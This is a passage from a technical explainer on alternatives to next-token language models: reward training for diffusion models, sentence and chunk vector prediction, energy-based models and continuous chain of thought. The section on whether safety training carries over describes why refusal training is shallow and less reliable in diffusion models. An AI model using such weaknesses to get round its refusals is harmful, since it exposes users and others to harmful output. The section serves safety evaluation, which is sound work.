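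Next-token models can apply the same formula to their scores for the next token. They are at more of a disadvantage when a classifier guides the output, because the classifier has to predict from an unfinished sentence how the whole text will turn out. With a diffusion model, the classifier can evaluate a rough draft of the entire text.

In 2022, Diffusion-LM steered short texts towards a chosen length, content or grammatical structure, and did much better than earlier methods that used a classifier to steer an unchanged next-token model. Its advantage was clearest for grammatical structure, which involves the whole sentence. Next-token models fine-tuned for each task were strong competitors on the simpler targets. Since then, assistants have learned to follow written instructions, which covers many of the same uses without a separate steering method.

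Later work applied guidance to discrete diffusion, where a program can't shift a token slightly and has to reweight the token probabilities instead. *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (2024) derived both forms of guidance for this case. It found uniform-state diffusion easier to steer because the model can keep changing tokens it has already written. Dang and Ermon's method for function calls also reweights probabilities, using a classifier that outputs only 1 or 0. For rules simple enough for an automaton to check, the method can compute the reweighted probabilities exactly at each pass.

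### Training on preferences and rewards

Developers usually finish an assistant's training by rewarding good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training adjusts the parameters in proportion to

(reward − average reward) × ∇ log p(answer | question)

Training on rewards makes better-than-average answers more probable and worse ones less probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains on pairs of answers, raising the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.

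Both methods need the log-probability of a whole answer. A next-token model provides it exactly in one forward pass, as the sum of its token log-probabilities. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that a masked diffusion model can't do this because the same answer can result from many sequences of partly filled drafts, and an exact calculation must account for all of them. Eight tokens revealed one at a time can be filled in 40,320 orders.

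In *d1*, Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) replaced the exact figure with a quick estimate. They masked the entire answer, ran the network once and added up the log-probabilities it gave to the answer's tokens, as if the tokens were independent. They also hid random parts of the question each time, which gave slightly different estimates and let them reuse each batch of answers for more updates. The table shows LLaDA's best score across three answer lengths.

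| Test | LLaDA | With worked examples | With reinforcement learning | With both (d1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.2 | 81.1 | 81.9 | 82.1 |
| MATH500 | 36.2 | 34.8 | 39.2 | 40.2 |
| Countdown | 20.7 | 23.8 | 37.1 | 42.2 |
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 11.7 | 16.5 | 18.4 | 22.1 |

The gains are modest in maths and large on the puzzles. They are also somewhat inflated, because Zhao and colleagues trained a separate model for each task and reported the best of several checkpoints for the models trained with reinforcement learning. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) criticises the estimate for ignoring how tokens depend on one another, which would make "New Angeles" as probable as "New York".

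Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, applied DPO with the diffusion training loss as a stand-in. With its sign reversed, the loss gives a lower bound B on the log-probability. For a preferred answer y and a rejected answer z, their score is

β × [ (B_new(y) − B_old(y)) − (B_new(z) − B_old(z)) ]

where "old" is the model before this training and β sets the strength. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the score after a function called the sigmoid squeezes it between 0 and 1.

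Each B is an average over random maskings, so estimates from a sample of maskings are noisy. Because the loss is a nonlinear function of the score, this noise biases the training as well as making it erratic. To reduce the noise, Zhu and colleagues use eight maskings per answer, each at a different damage level, and give the old and new models the same maskings. A masking that hides the hardest words then lowers both models' bounds, so the difference between them changes little.

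After LLaDA was trained on 350,000 pairs, its scores rose by 4.7 points on GSM8K, 3.0 on HumanEval and 4.0 on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Zhu and colleagues consider the gap between the lower bound and the true log-probability negligible in a well-trained model, but *GDSD* (2026) reports that the resulting bias can make reinforcement learning collapse. Bad answers are a particular concern because training lowers their bound. Raising a lower bound raises the minimum possible true value, but lowering it doesn't guarantee that the true value falls.

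Another workaround rewards the passes that produced the answer, without using the probability of the answer itself. Each pass is one decision, and the network's outputs give the probability of what the program chose in that pass. *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (Kunde, Doudi and colleagues, 2026) derives a training rule of this kind. Learning from every pass would take too much computation, so the method uses the model's uncertainty to select passes. It judges a partly filled draft by having the model complete it in a single pass and scoring the result.

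These methods have moved beyond small experiments. *LLaDA2.1* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with a bound computed block by block, which made long texts and large training runs feasible. DiffusionGemma's training also included reinforcement learning. The missing log-probability therefore makes reward training noisier and more complicated for diffusion models, but does not prevent it.

### Whether safety training carries over

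Developers use much the same methods to teach assistants to refuse harmful requests. For next-token models, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that this training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. That is often enough, because later tokens depend on the opening, so a reply that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

A model that writes in any order may write later parts of a reply before its opening, so the opening has less influence over the rest. In refusal training, the visible words in the model's drafts also come from a proper refusal, so it gets little practice at recovering from a bad start. Safety researchers tested open diffusion models in 2025 and found the models' refusals less reliable than ordinary use suggested.

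Writing in blocks restores some of the left-to-right order, but a block of 256 tokens can contain an entire short reply. Uniform-state diffusion could in principle help because the model can replace words it has already written, but only if its training teaches it to do so for safety reasons. If a model is converted from a next-token model, the original's safety results are not enough, and its developers need to repeat the tests with the sampler and writing order that people will use.

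## Predicting vectors that stand for a chunk or a sentence

In the diffusion models described so far, each position in a draft stands for one token. In another group of proposals, one vector stands for a chunk of several tokens or a whole sentence, and the model predicts the next vector.

The main reason to predict vectors is efficiency. Each token carries only about 15 bits, yet the model runs all its layers to choose it. A vector can hold more information just by having more numbers. A bigger vocabulary can't solve the problem because, with 32,000 tokens, one entry for every sequence of four would require more than a billion billion entries, and the softmax would have to score each one.

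Wyatt and colleagues add that people reason in ideas and sentences, while tokens are often only parts of words. But they cite evidence that ordinary transformers already form internal representations of people, places and multi-word terms, so this second motive is weaker.

### Encoder, predictor and decoder

These proposals share a basic scheme:

1. An encoder turns each stretch of text into a vector.
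2. A predictor, usually a transformer, reads the text so far and predicts the next vector.
3. A decoder turns the predicted vector back into text.

The model is still autoregressive and works from left to right, but it takes fewer steps. With four tokens to a vector, a 1,000-token text takes 250 steps of the large network instead of 1,000. Attention compares each position with the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons falls about sixteenfold, from roughly 500,000 to 31,000 per layer.

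Predicting the vector is the hard part, because a softmax gives a probability to every entry in a finite list, but there are infinitely many possible vectors.

### Large Concept Models: one vector per sentence

In *Large Concept Models*, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) built a model at Meta that predicts whole sentences, which they call concepts. They used an existing encoder and decoder, SONAR, which had learned to translate between 200 languages through a single vector per sentence. They left SONAR unchanged and trained only the predictor.

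The simplest version minimised the squared distance between the predicted vector and the true one. This fails when a text could continue in more than one way. Suppose vectors are single numbers and two sentences, at 0 and 1, are equally likely to come next. Predicting 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.25, while predicting either sentence gives 0.5. Training therefore favours the midpoint, which may not stand for any sensible sentence.

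The measurements fit this explanation. On web text, the squared-error model's predictions were closer to the true vectors (a distance of 0.204) than the best diffusion version's (0.265). When Barrault and colleagues decoded the predictions into text and encoded them again, both distances were 0.261. The squared-error model's sentences also had almost no connection to the text before them.

The diffusion versions instead start from random noise and remove it over 40 steps, so different noise can lead to different sentences. One version uses a single network to process the earlier sentences and remove the noise, while another uses a separate network for each task. Barrault and colleagues also tried replacing each vector with a sum of 64 entries from learned lists, which makes the prediction discrete again. Even with all 64 entries, these sums reached only about 70% of the original vectors'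 reconstruction score, though fine-tuning SONAR's decoder on such sums improved the score.

The table compares how well versions with 1.6 billion parameters write short stories. The last row shows a next-token model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on the same data.

| Model | Overlap with reference story (ROUGE-L) | Coherence (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 23.7 | 0.482 |
| Learned lists, predicting entries | 28.0 | 0.704 |
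| Learned lists, predicting vectors | 30.9 | 0.847 |
| Diffusion, one network | 33.4 | 0.968 |
| Diffusion, two networks | 33.6 | 0.938 |
| Next-token prediction | 34.9 | 0.984 |

Diffusion recovers most of what squared error loses, but the slightly smaller next-token model still scores highest on both measures.

### Summaries from the 7-billion-parameter version

Barrault and colleagues then trained a two-network diffusion model with 7 billion parameters on 2.7 trillion tokens, or 142 billion sentences. They compared its news summaries with those of next-token models of similar size. They measured fluency as the average probability that a sentence is acceptable English, estimated by a separate classifier.

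| Author of the summaries | CNN/Daily Mail: overlap | Fluency | XSum: overlap | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Concept Model, 7B | 36.5 | 0.767 | 23.7 | 0.683 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.0 | 0.973 | 20.4 | 0.941 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.1 | 0.972 | 21.2 | 0.922 |
| Gemma 7B | 31.1 | 0.963 | 18.2 | 0.769 |
| Human writers | – | 0.850 | – | 0.987 |

The concept model's summaries overlap most with the human ones but are the least fluent. Barrault and colleagues suggest that the classifier may favour text from language models, since it also marked down the human summaries in the first set. That can't explain the low fluency in the second set, where the human summaries scored 0.987. When expanding a CNN/Daily Mail summary into a full article, the concept model's fluency fell to 0.474, while the next-token models scored between 0.844 and 0.959.

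The predictor's best results are in languages other than English. It was trained only on English, but SONAR could encode and decode the others. On news summaries in the six languages that both models officially support, its overlap score averaged 20.2, against 19.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. It also scored above 20 in several languages with little training text, including Burmese, Hausa and Welsh.

The efficiency gain is smaller than one would expect from the number of sentences. A 1,000-token text has about 53 sentences at the training data's average of 19 tokens per sentence. The denoising network runs 40 times for each sentence, or about 2,100 times in total, and SONAR's decoder then writes the words one token at a time. Barrault and colleagues calculate that the whole process still takes fewer operations than Llama 2 7B unless sentences are about 10 tokens or shorter, but they did not measure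 its speed.

### CALM: four tokens per vector

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a much smaller unit. Its model, CALM, usually compresses K = 4 tokens into one vector, and its decoder recovers all four at once. CALM also predicts each vector in a single step, without diffusion.

An encoder and decoder trained together could compress four tokens into a vector of just 10 numbers and recover over 99.9% of the tokens. But a tiny error in predicting such a vector can make the decoder produce four unrelated tokens. Shao and colleagues therefore used 128 numbers and trained the decoder to tolerate errors by adding noise to the vectors, randomly removing 15% of their numbers, and hiding 15% of the input tokens. The decoder still recovered over 99.9% of tokens when the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.3 in each number.

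This design can also avoid clashes like "New Angeles" because the vector is the only random choice, and the decoder derives all four tokens from it. A clash can still occur if the predicted vector falls between those of two valid chunks.

Shao and colleagues first tried feeding each predicted vector back into the transformer, but the model had trouble extracting the meaning from it. CALM instead decodes the vector into four tokens, combines their embeddings, and uses the result as the next input. This scored 4.70 on the quality measure described below, where higher is better, compared with 3.25 for feeding back the vector.

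### Training and scoring without probabilities

CALM's output layer takes the transformer's hidden state and some random numbers, and returns a vector. Different random numbers give different vectors, but nothing in the model states how probable each one is. Cross-entropy training needs that probability, so Shao and colleagues train with a loss that needs only samples:

loss = 2 × average distance from samples to the true vector − average distance between two samples

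The first term raises the loss when samples are far from the true vector, and the second lowers it when samples differ from each other. In the earlier example, with valid sentences at 0 and 1, always predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 2 × 0.5 − 0 = 1. Predicting 0 and 1 equally often gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the model does better by producing both sentences than by averaging them.

With squared distances, both strategies would have a loss of 0.5, because only the average of the samples would matter. Shao and colleagues tested squared distances, and the model's quality score fell to 0. They call their formula an energy loss, after the energy score, a statistical measure. This use of "energy" is unrelated to the energy that energy-based models assign to whole candidate texts.

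Perplexity also requires probabilities, so they replaced it with BrierLM, which uses the Brier score from weather forecasting. For a model's probabilities P and the true text y, this is

2 × P(y) − sum over all x of P(x)²

Two samples from the model are enough to estimate the Brier score. A pair scores 1 if at least one sample is right, 0 if both are wrong and different, and −1 if both are wrong and identical. The negative score penalises a model for being confidently wrong. BrierLM combines the scores for sequences of one to four tokens and multiplies the result by 100. In tests on ordinary next-token models, it tracked cross-entropy closely, with a correlation of −0.966.

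Lowering the temperature is harder too. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results. CALM can do this exactly by drawing two chunks and keeping them only if they are identical, but two four-token chunks rarely match. A faster approximation draws many chunks at once and favours those that repeat. It needed about 200 samples per step to match an ordinary model at a temperature of 0.5. The output layer has about a tenth of the model's parameters, so running it 200 times takes well over ten times the arithmetic of a normal step.

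### How much compute CALM saves

The table compares CALM with standard transformers trained on the same text. The comparison uses plain sampling, so it leaves out the extra computation needed to lower the temperature.

| Model | Parameters | Training operations (× 10²⁰) | Operations per token generated (× 10⁸) | BrierLM (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-S | 281 million | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.05 |
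| Transformer-M | 465 million | 11.9 | 7.9 | 7.07 |
| Transformer-L | 849 million | 22.5 | 15.0 | 8.98 |
| CALM-M | 371 million | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.72 |
| CALM-L | 735 million | 7.7 | 4.6 | 6.58 |
| CALM-XL | 1.82 billion | 19.5 | 9.4 | 8.53 |

Shao and colleagues emphasise that CALM-M needs 44% fewer operations than Transformer-S to train and 34% fewer to generate text. They describe the two models as comparable in quality, but CALM-M scores about 5% lower.

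A fairer estimate compares each CALM model with a standard transformer of the same quality, interpolated from the transformers in the table. On that basis, CALM-L saves about 18% in training and 26% in generation, while CALM-XL saves only about 3% in training but 30% in generation. Only the saving in training shrinks as the models grow, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The advantage could exceed these figures when the model serves a single user, because reading the weights then takes most of the time. CALM-XL has about twice as many parameters as Transformer-L but reads most of them only once for every four tokens.

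Changing the chunk size separates the effect of predicting vectors from that of using larger units. With one token per vector, CALM needed more operations than a standard transformer and scored lower, so predicting vectors is a disadvantage in itself. Two tokens per vector nearly halved the computation with little loss of quality, and four made CALM more efficient than the standard models. With eight, quality fell further. Shao and colleagues suspect that larger models could handle longer chunks, but they have not tested this.

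### Vectors as plans and as training targets

Plan-then-generate models also predict vectors, but use them to guide ordinary token-by-token generation. *PLANNER* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses a plan of, for example, 16 vectors for a paragraph of up to 512 tokens. Diffusion starts from noise and refines all 16 vectors together. A decoder based on GPT-2 then generates the paragraph from the plan, one token at a time.

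PLANNER aims to make long texts more varied and less repetitive, but it doesn't reduce the number of token steps. Given a prompt that repeated "Horrible hotel", a fine-tuned GPT-2 that always chose the most probable token began every review with "The hotel was" and got stuck repeating a complaint about the food. PLANNER's decoder also always chose the most probable token, but its plans varied, and the most common first word began only 10.6% of its reviews. Random sampling gave GPT-2 nearly as much variety in the first word, though the sampled review that Zhang and colleagues print still repeats itself.

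Barrault and colleagues had their concept model predict a vector for the topic of the next stretch of text before writing its sentences. This raised coherence only slightly, from 2.74 to 2.82 out of 5, as judged by Llama 3.1 8B.

LLM-JEPA uses vector prediction only in training. It learns from pairs of texts that express the same thing in different ways, such as a request in English and the matching database query. Its loss has the form

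next-token loss + λ × distance between the predicted and actual vectors of the second text

where λ sets the weight of the extra term. After training, the model generates tokens in the usual way and needs no decoder for its vectors. The drawback is that the method depends on paired data, which most text doesn't provide. Pu, Fan and Lian (2026), in *ER-JEPA*, also point out that aligning the two vectors closely doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. They store training pairs and reuse them in later steps, which gave better results than LLM-JEPA on four datasets.

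### Fragile vectors and readable text

Predicting vectors introduces a new kind of error, in which a nearly correct vector decodes into the wrong text. Barrault and colleagues measured this by adding noise to the SONAR vectors of 50 million pieces of text. The most fragile pieces were typically links, references, identification codes and numbers, which a reader can't easily correct from context. Training the decoder on noisy vectors raised its reconstruction score on web text from 75.7 to 87.5 out of 100.

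CALM's small chunks are much safer. Still, an accuracy of 99.9% means about one wrong token in 1,000, which may not matter in an essay but can break a computer program. That accuracy was measured on vectors of real text with noise added, and predicted vectors may contain larger errors.

The missing probabilities also affect later training, because reinforcement learning and many forms of distillation rely on them. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that both methods would have to be reformulated for CALM. CALM can only draw samples, whereas masked diffusion models can estimate a bound on the log-probability.

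How much people can read depends on what the model uses as input for its next prediction. CALM turns each prediction into tokens before continuing, so its text is readable after every chunk. A Large Concept Model continues from the predicted vector itself. People can decode that vector into a sentence, but the decoder may turn an unusual vector into the nearest ordinary sentence, which leaves out part of what the model is working from. Partly denoised vectors are even harder to interpret. Both systems still use vectors to produce text for the user, whereas continuous chain of thought uses them for intermediate reasoning that the user doesn't see.

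### Follow-ups to sentence and chunk vectors

Several later systems change how the model learns or uses its vectors. *SONAR-LLM* keeps SONAR's sentence vectors but trains the predictor with cross-entropy on the decoded tokens. This removes the diffusion steps and lets the model train on probabilities again, though the largest SONAR-LLM model has only 1.3 billion parameters. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) adds a module that works on a shortened sequence of discrete concepts. The resulting model's advantage over a baseline grew as the training texts lengthened from 512 to 2,048 tokens, which supports the idea that larger units help with long-range structure.

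Other researchers combine the vectors with diffusion. *CRoCoDiL* uses sentence-level vectors to guide a masked diffusion model, so that tokens filled in together have a shared meaning to follow. *Language Modeling with Continuous Latent Diffusion* reports that vectors can reconstruct text accurately and still be hard to predict. Aligning them with the internal representations of a trained language model was critical, and the resulting system matched GPT-2 under the same training conditions. This fits Dieleman's view, in *Continuous diffusion language models*, that the main obstacle is learning a good vector space rather than running diffusion in it.

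The strongest result at scale comes from *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment*, which extends the Large Concept Model to images and video by mapping them into SONAR's space. The extended model matched leading vision–language models at captioning and answering questions, and outperformed them in 61 languages other than English.

None of these follow-ups shows a vector-predicting model matching a large next-token model across general text tasks. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and captioning is only a small part of what current assistants do. Barrault and colleagues expected that catching up with the leading models would take better vectors, more careful training data and more than 70 billion parameters. Their largest model had 7 billion.

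## Energy-based models: scoring whole candidate texts

Unlike CALM, which can generate a text but gives no probability for it, an energy-based model can score any finished text but has no direct way to generate one. The network takes a candidate text x and returns a single number, the energy E(x), which is lower for better candidates.

### Ranking is easy, normalising is not

Energies correspond to probabilities through

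P(x) = exp(−E(x)) ÷ Z

where Z is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over every possible text. This is the softmax again, applied to whole texts instead of single tokens. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, worked with passages of 40 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,096, which gives about 10¹⁸⁸ possible texts. No computer can add up that many terms.

Ranking candidates doesn't require Z. Suppose a network gives these energies to four phrases:

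| Candidate | Energy | exp(−energy) | Probability if no other texts existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 1.0 | 0.368 | 0.619 |
| Los Angeles | 1.5 | 0.223 | 0.375 |
| New Angeles | 6.0 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Los York | 7.0 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Here Z is 0.594. Allowing other texts would raise Z and shrink all four probabilities in the same proportion, so "New York" would still be 1.65 times as probable as "Los Angeles".

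Training is harder without Z. When next-token training raises the probability of the true token, the other probabilities have to fall. Lowering one text's energy does nothing to the others, so a careless training method could give every text the same low energy. Writing is also harder, because a program has to search for texts with low energy. (Finding the single most probable text can be hard for next-token models too, as *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) notes.)

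By the chain rule of probability, every energy-based model has an equivalent next-token model. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact correspondence. In the example, the probability of "New" as the first word is (0.368 + 0.002) ÷ 0.594, or 0.62. The sum in parentheses includes every possible continuation of "New", and longer texts can have an enormous number of them.

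### Texts that are easy to check but hard to predict

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, built the best theoretical case for energy-based models on that sum. Each of their texts is a logic formula followed by values that make it true, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄), 1101

This text is easy to check. A₁ is true, so both brackets are true. An energy-based model could check any such text in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the text's length.

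After reading only the formula, a next-token model has to compute the probability that the first value is 1. Lin and colleagues make all satisfying assignments of a formula equally likely. Of the 16 possible assignments here, 11 satisfy the formula and 8 of those start with 1, so the probability is 8/11, or 0.73. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments. Good algorithms avoid trying them all, but nobody knows one that runs in polynomial time on every formula.

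Even telling whether the probability is above zero is hard. For any formula F, the formula "not A₁, or F", where A₁ is a variable that F doesn't use, always has solutions that start with 0. It has solutions that start with 1 exactly when F can be satisfied. A next-token model that correctly distinguished zero from nonzero for the probability of starting with 1 would therefore determine whether F has a solution.

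The theorem assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time. P/poly is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time when given an advice string of polynomial size that depends only on the input's length. The advice string stands for the trained parameters, so the result holds however much data and computation went into training. The assumption is widely believed and at least as strong as P ≠ NP. It rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, so a slower algorithm that still beats trying every assignment wouldn't contradict it. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a related result assuming only P ≠ NP, for models that don't get extra parameters for longer texts.

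Under this assumption, no next-token model of polynomial size and running time gives positive probability to all the valid texts and no others. In practice, a softmax gives every token some probability, so invalid texts always get some too. Lin and colleagues prove that such a model must also give some invalid text at least as much probability as some valid one.

This is a worst-case result about one constructed language, and Lin and colleagues don't know whether it extends to most languages that are easy to check. An energy-based model only checks the answer, so finding values that satisfy a given formula is as hard as before.

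### What a chain of thought changes

The theorem applies to a model that has to produce each visible symbol without hidden working. With hidden working, a model can privately write 1101, then write a formula that those values satisfy, then write 1101 again, and each step is easy. Lin and colleagues prove that hidden text of polynomial length, written before the output, lets next-token models produce exactly the valid texts of this language, or of any other language in NP. The drawback is that the probability of a visible text becomes a sum over all the hidden texts that could have led to it. Unlike an energy-based model, such a model is therefore easy to sample from but hard to score texts with.

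The trick fails when a user supplies the formula, because the model then has to search. By the same assumption, no chain of thought of polynomial length is enough for every formula, though a longer one could be. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) argues that a model that keeps reading its own output can in principle carry out any computation. An energy-based model has to do the same search, so the theorem gives it a much smaller advantage over models that reason at length than over models that answer at once.

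### Rescoring a next-token model's samples

In pilot experiments by Lin and colleagues, energy-based models trained from scratch predicted text worse than comparable next-token models. Adding an energy to a finished next-token model worked better. Deng and colleagues define this combination, a residual energy model, as

P(x) = P_LM(x) × exp(−E(x)) ÷ Z

where P_LM is the next-token model's probability. They train the energy network as a classifier that separates human text from the model's own samples. Human text should get negative energy and generated text positive energy, and the training never needs Z. To write, a program draws many samples from the next-token model, scores them all, and picks one with probability proportional to exp(−E).

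The table gives estimated perplexities on news.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token, small | 203 million | 17.6 |
| Next-token, large | 408 million | 15.7 |
| Small model plus left-to-right scorer | 406 million | 15.6 |
| Small model plus two-way scorer | 328 million | 14.6 |

The left-to-right scorer did little better than a larger next-token model. Most of the advantage came from letting the scorer read in both directions, which it can do because the text is already finished. Human judges preferred the output of the two-way versions to that of ordinary models in 56% to 60% of comparisons.

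The sampling took a lot of computation because the program drew 10,000 continuations of 40 tokens each, or 400,000 tokens, and kept only 40 tokens. The energy can also only select among continuations that the next-token model produces, and Deng and colleagues warn that the number of samples needed becomes impractical when the base model is weak.

### Energy corrections inside diffusion

In masked diffusion, a whole-text score can catch clashes between tokens drawn in the same pass, such as "New Angeles". *Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation* (Xu, Geffner and colleagues, 2024) introduced EDLM, which draws several complete drafts in each pass, scores them in parallel and keeps one. In the two-city example, where half of all drafts clash, a perfect scorer choosing between two drafts fails only if both clash, which happens a quarter of the time. With eight drafts, all of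 them clash about once in 256 times.

On web text, the plain diffusion model had a perplexity of at most 23.8, and a next-token model of the same design had 17.6. EDLM with a scorer trained the same way as Deng's reached 21.5, closing a little over a third of the gap. Another version reached 17.6, but its scorer was the next-token model itself, so that figure is weak evidence of what diffusion adds.

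EDLM with 512 steps produced text about as good and as varied as plain diffusion with 1,024. But scoring takes time, so the actual speed-up was at most 1.3 times. Xu and colleagues achieved that speed-up by scoring only two drafts per pass, and only in the first fifth of the process, when the model has little text to go on and produces the most clashes.

### Energy-Based Transformers

Both of those methods rely on another model to propose candidates. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, use the energy itself to find the prediction. Their language model still writes one token at a time, from left to right, so it scores a candidate next token and not a whole text. It starts with a random guess at the next token's probabilities, computes the energy of that guess given the text so far, and moves the guess downhill:

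new guess = guess − α × ∇E(text so far, guess)

Here α is the step size. For example, if the guess were a single number y with energy (y − 3)², three steps from y = 0 with α = 0.25 would give 1.5, 2.25 and 2.63, approaching the minimum at 3. In training, the program takes a few such steps, compares the final guess with the true token by cross-entropy, and adjusts the network so that the descent ends closer to that token. Training this way requires no bad examples.

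It also increases the computation needed for training. One descent step takes 10 operations per parameter per token instead of the usual 6, because training has to compute gradients of gradients. The network also processes a guess alongside every real token, which doubles the count to 20. Two steps take 40 operations, about 6.7 times the usual number.

Gladstone and colleagues report that their Energy-Based Transformers improve up to 35% faster than standard transformers as training scales up. Their models are small, with a stated limit of 800 million parameters, and the largest listed for the text-scaling runs has 396 million, excluding embeddings. They expect the faster rate to make Energy-Based Transformers outperform standard transformers at the size of current models.

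The method looks unlikely to overtake transformers as compute grows. *Transformers Energized*, an article about the work, reports that it needs about ten times a transformer's compute to reach the same perplexity and improves only 3% faster per added operation. If that means a line 3% steeper on a logarithmic scale, compute would have to grow by a factor of more than 10³⁰ before the method caught up. The case for it is stronger where data runs out before compute does.

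Gladstone and colleagues also let the model take more steps per token and choose the lowest-energy result of several attempts. This improved perplexity by up to 29% on text unlike the training data, while a standard transformer, which makes one pass per token, could not improve this way. But the comparison leaves out chain of thought, which models this small can't use. The gains from choosing among attempts grew with more training on just one of the benchmarks, a test of matching brackets. In a blog post titled *Energy-Based Transformers*, Rudraraju found no independent replication ten months after the paper appeared.

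Another weakness appeared when Gladstone and colleagues tried generating images from captions. Many different images fitted each caption, and the model often produced a blurred average of them. This matters for extending the method to whole passages, because most prompts also have many good answers.

### Inference as optimisation, or sampling and ranking

LeCun wants models to produce answers by optimisation, searching for the output with the lowest energy, a score that is lower the better an output fits the problem. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) compares this to a change in linguistics in the 1990s, when Optimality Theory replaced step-by-step rules for building a form with a description of what makes a form good.

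The case for energy-based models rests largely on the claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, it is easier to see that a path leads out of a maze than to find one, and a network that has learned to check paths may handle larger mazes better than one that has learned to draw them. The search for a good candidate can also run longer on harder problems. Energies can be added, so a developer could combine one that scores fluency with one that scores whether a text follows a rule, without retraining either.

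Ordinary models can get much of the benefit of scoring whole texts by sampling. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, ten independent attempts include a correct one 89% of the time, and a reliable verifier can pick it out. Shekhar (2026), in *Energy Based Models*, cites a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues in which an energy-based ranker with only 55 million parameters raised Llama 3's scores to 90.7% on GSM8K and 63.7% on MATH. The result supports energy-based scoring of whole chains of thought, but next-token prediction still generates them.

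If sampling produces the right answer only once in a million attempts, ranking ten samples will probably miss it, but a search that moves toward lower energy might find it. The search needs a smooth, accurate energy function, and a strong search can also find bad answers that the scorer wrongly rates highly. Gladstone and colleagues argue that training the scorer and the search as one model prevents this, but their evidence comes from small models.

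Reward training narrows the difference further. When reinforcement learning penalises a model for moving away from its original probabilities, the ideal result is

P(x) ∝ P_original(x) × exp(reward(x) ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. This is a residual energy model, with −reward ÷ β as the energy. If two answers start out equally likely and earn rewards of 1 and 0, β = 0.5 raises the better one to 0.88. Blondel and colleagues make this connection central to their account. Training then builds the preference into the next-token probabilities, and the model needs no search when it writes.

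### Energy-based systems in 2026

Recent research mostly adds energies to ordinary language models. In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) train a language model so that its continuations match human ones in their overall statistics, measured on internal features of the text. In their experiments, this method was as accurate as reinforcement learning with checkable answers, without needing a reward or a verifier. *NRGPT* (2026) changes GPT slightly so that its layers move tokens across an energy landscape. Under some conditions this movement is exactly gradient descent, but those conditions don't necessarily produce the best models.

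Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning* claims that discrete tokens fundamentally limit how well language models can reason. It proposes that energy-based models do the reasoning while language models handle coordination and put the results into words. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the mathematical conjectures that language models settled in 2026 by writing tokens. To support the proposal, the company would need to show that its system outperforms an ordinary language model that samples and ranks its answers with the same amount of compute.

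## Continuous chain of thought: reasoning in vectors between tokens

The complaint that tokens limit reasoning also motivates a smaller change to ordinary language models, called continuous chain of thought. The model passes hidden states from one reasoning step to the next instead of writing the steps out, but it still gives its answer in tokens.

### What a token leaves behind

When a model writes a token, it reduces its final hidden state to one choice from the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, that choice carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. In QwQ-32B, one of the models examined in *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026), the hidden state nominally holds 81,920 bits (5,120 numbers of 16 bits each), about 4,900 times as many. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess, describes the reduction to a single token as a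 collapse that every step of written reasoning has to go through.

The ratio overstates how much usable information the vector could carry. The last digits of each number are mostly rounding noise, and the layers that read the vector can use only patterns they learned to recognise in training. This problem appeared in CALM, whose transformer did worse when fed predicted vectors than when fed the decoded tokens.

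The KV cache also carries information between steps, but each layer computes its keys and values from its own input, so the last layer's output reaches the next position only through the token. Feeding the hidden state back makes results from late in the network directly available to the first layer.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) gives another motive for reasoning in vectors. A model uses nearly the same computation on every token in a written chain of thought, although most tokens only make the text fluent and a few require difficult planning.

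### Coconut: replacing written steps in stages

Hao and colleagues call their method Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". It works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and a marker that opens the latent mode. The last layer produces a hidden state at the marker.
2. The program skips the choice of a token and uses this hidden state as the next input. No conversion is necessary, because hidden states and token embeddings have the same length.
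3. The network runs again, and its new hidden state becomes the following input. This happens a fixed number of times, such as six for school maths problems.
4. A closing marker returns the model to next-token prediction, and it writes the answer.

Training starts with written reasoning and removes it from the front. For maths, two continuous thoughts (marked v) replace each written step:

```
Stage 0:  question | step 1 | step 2 | step 3 | answer
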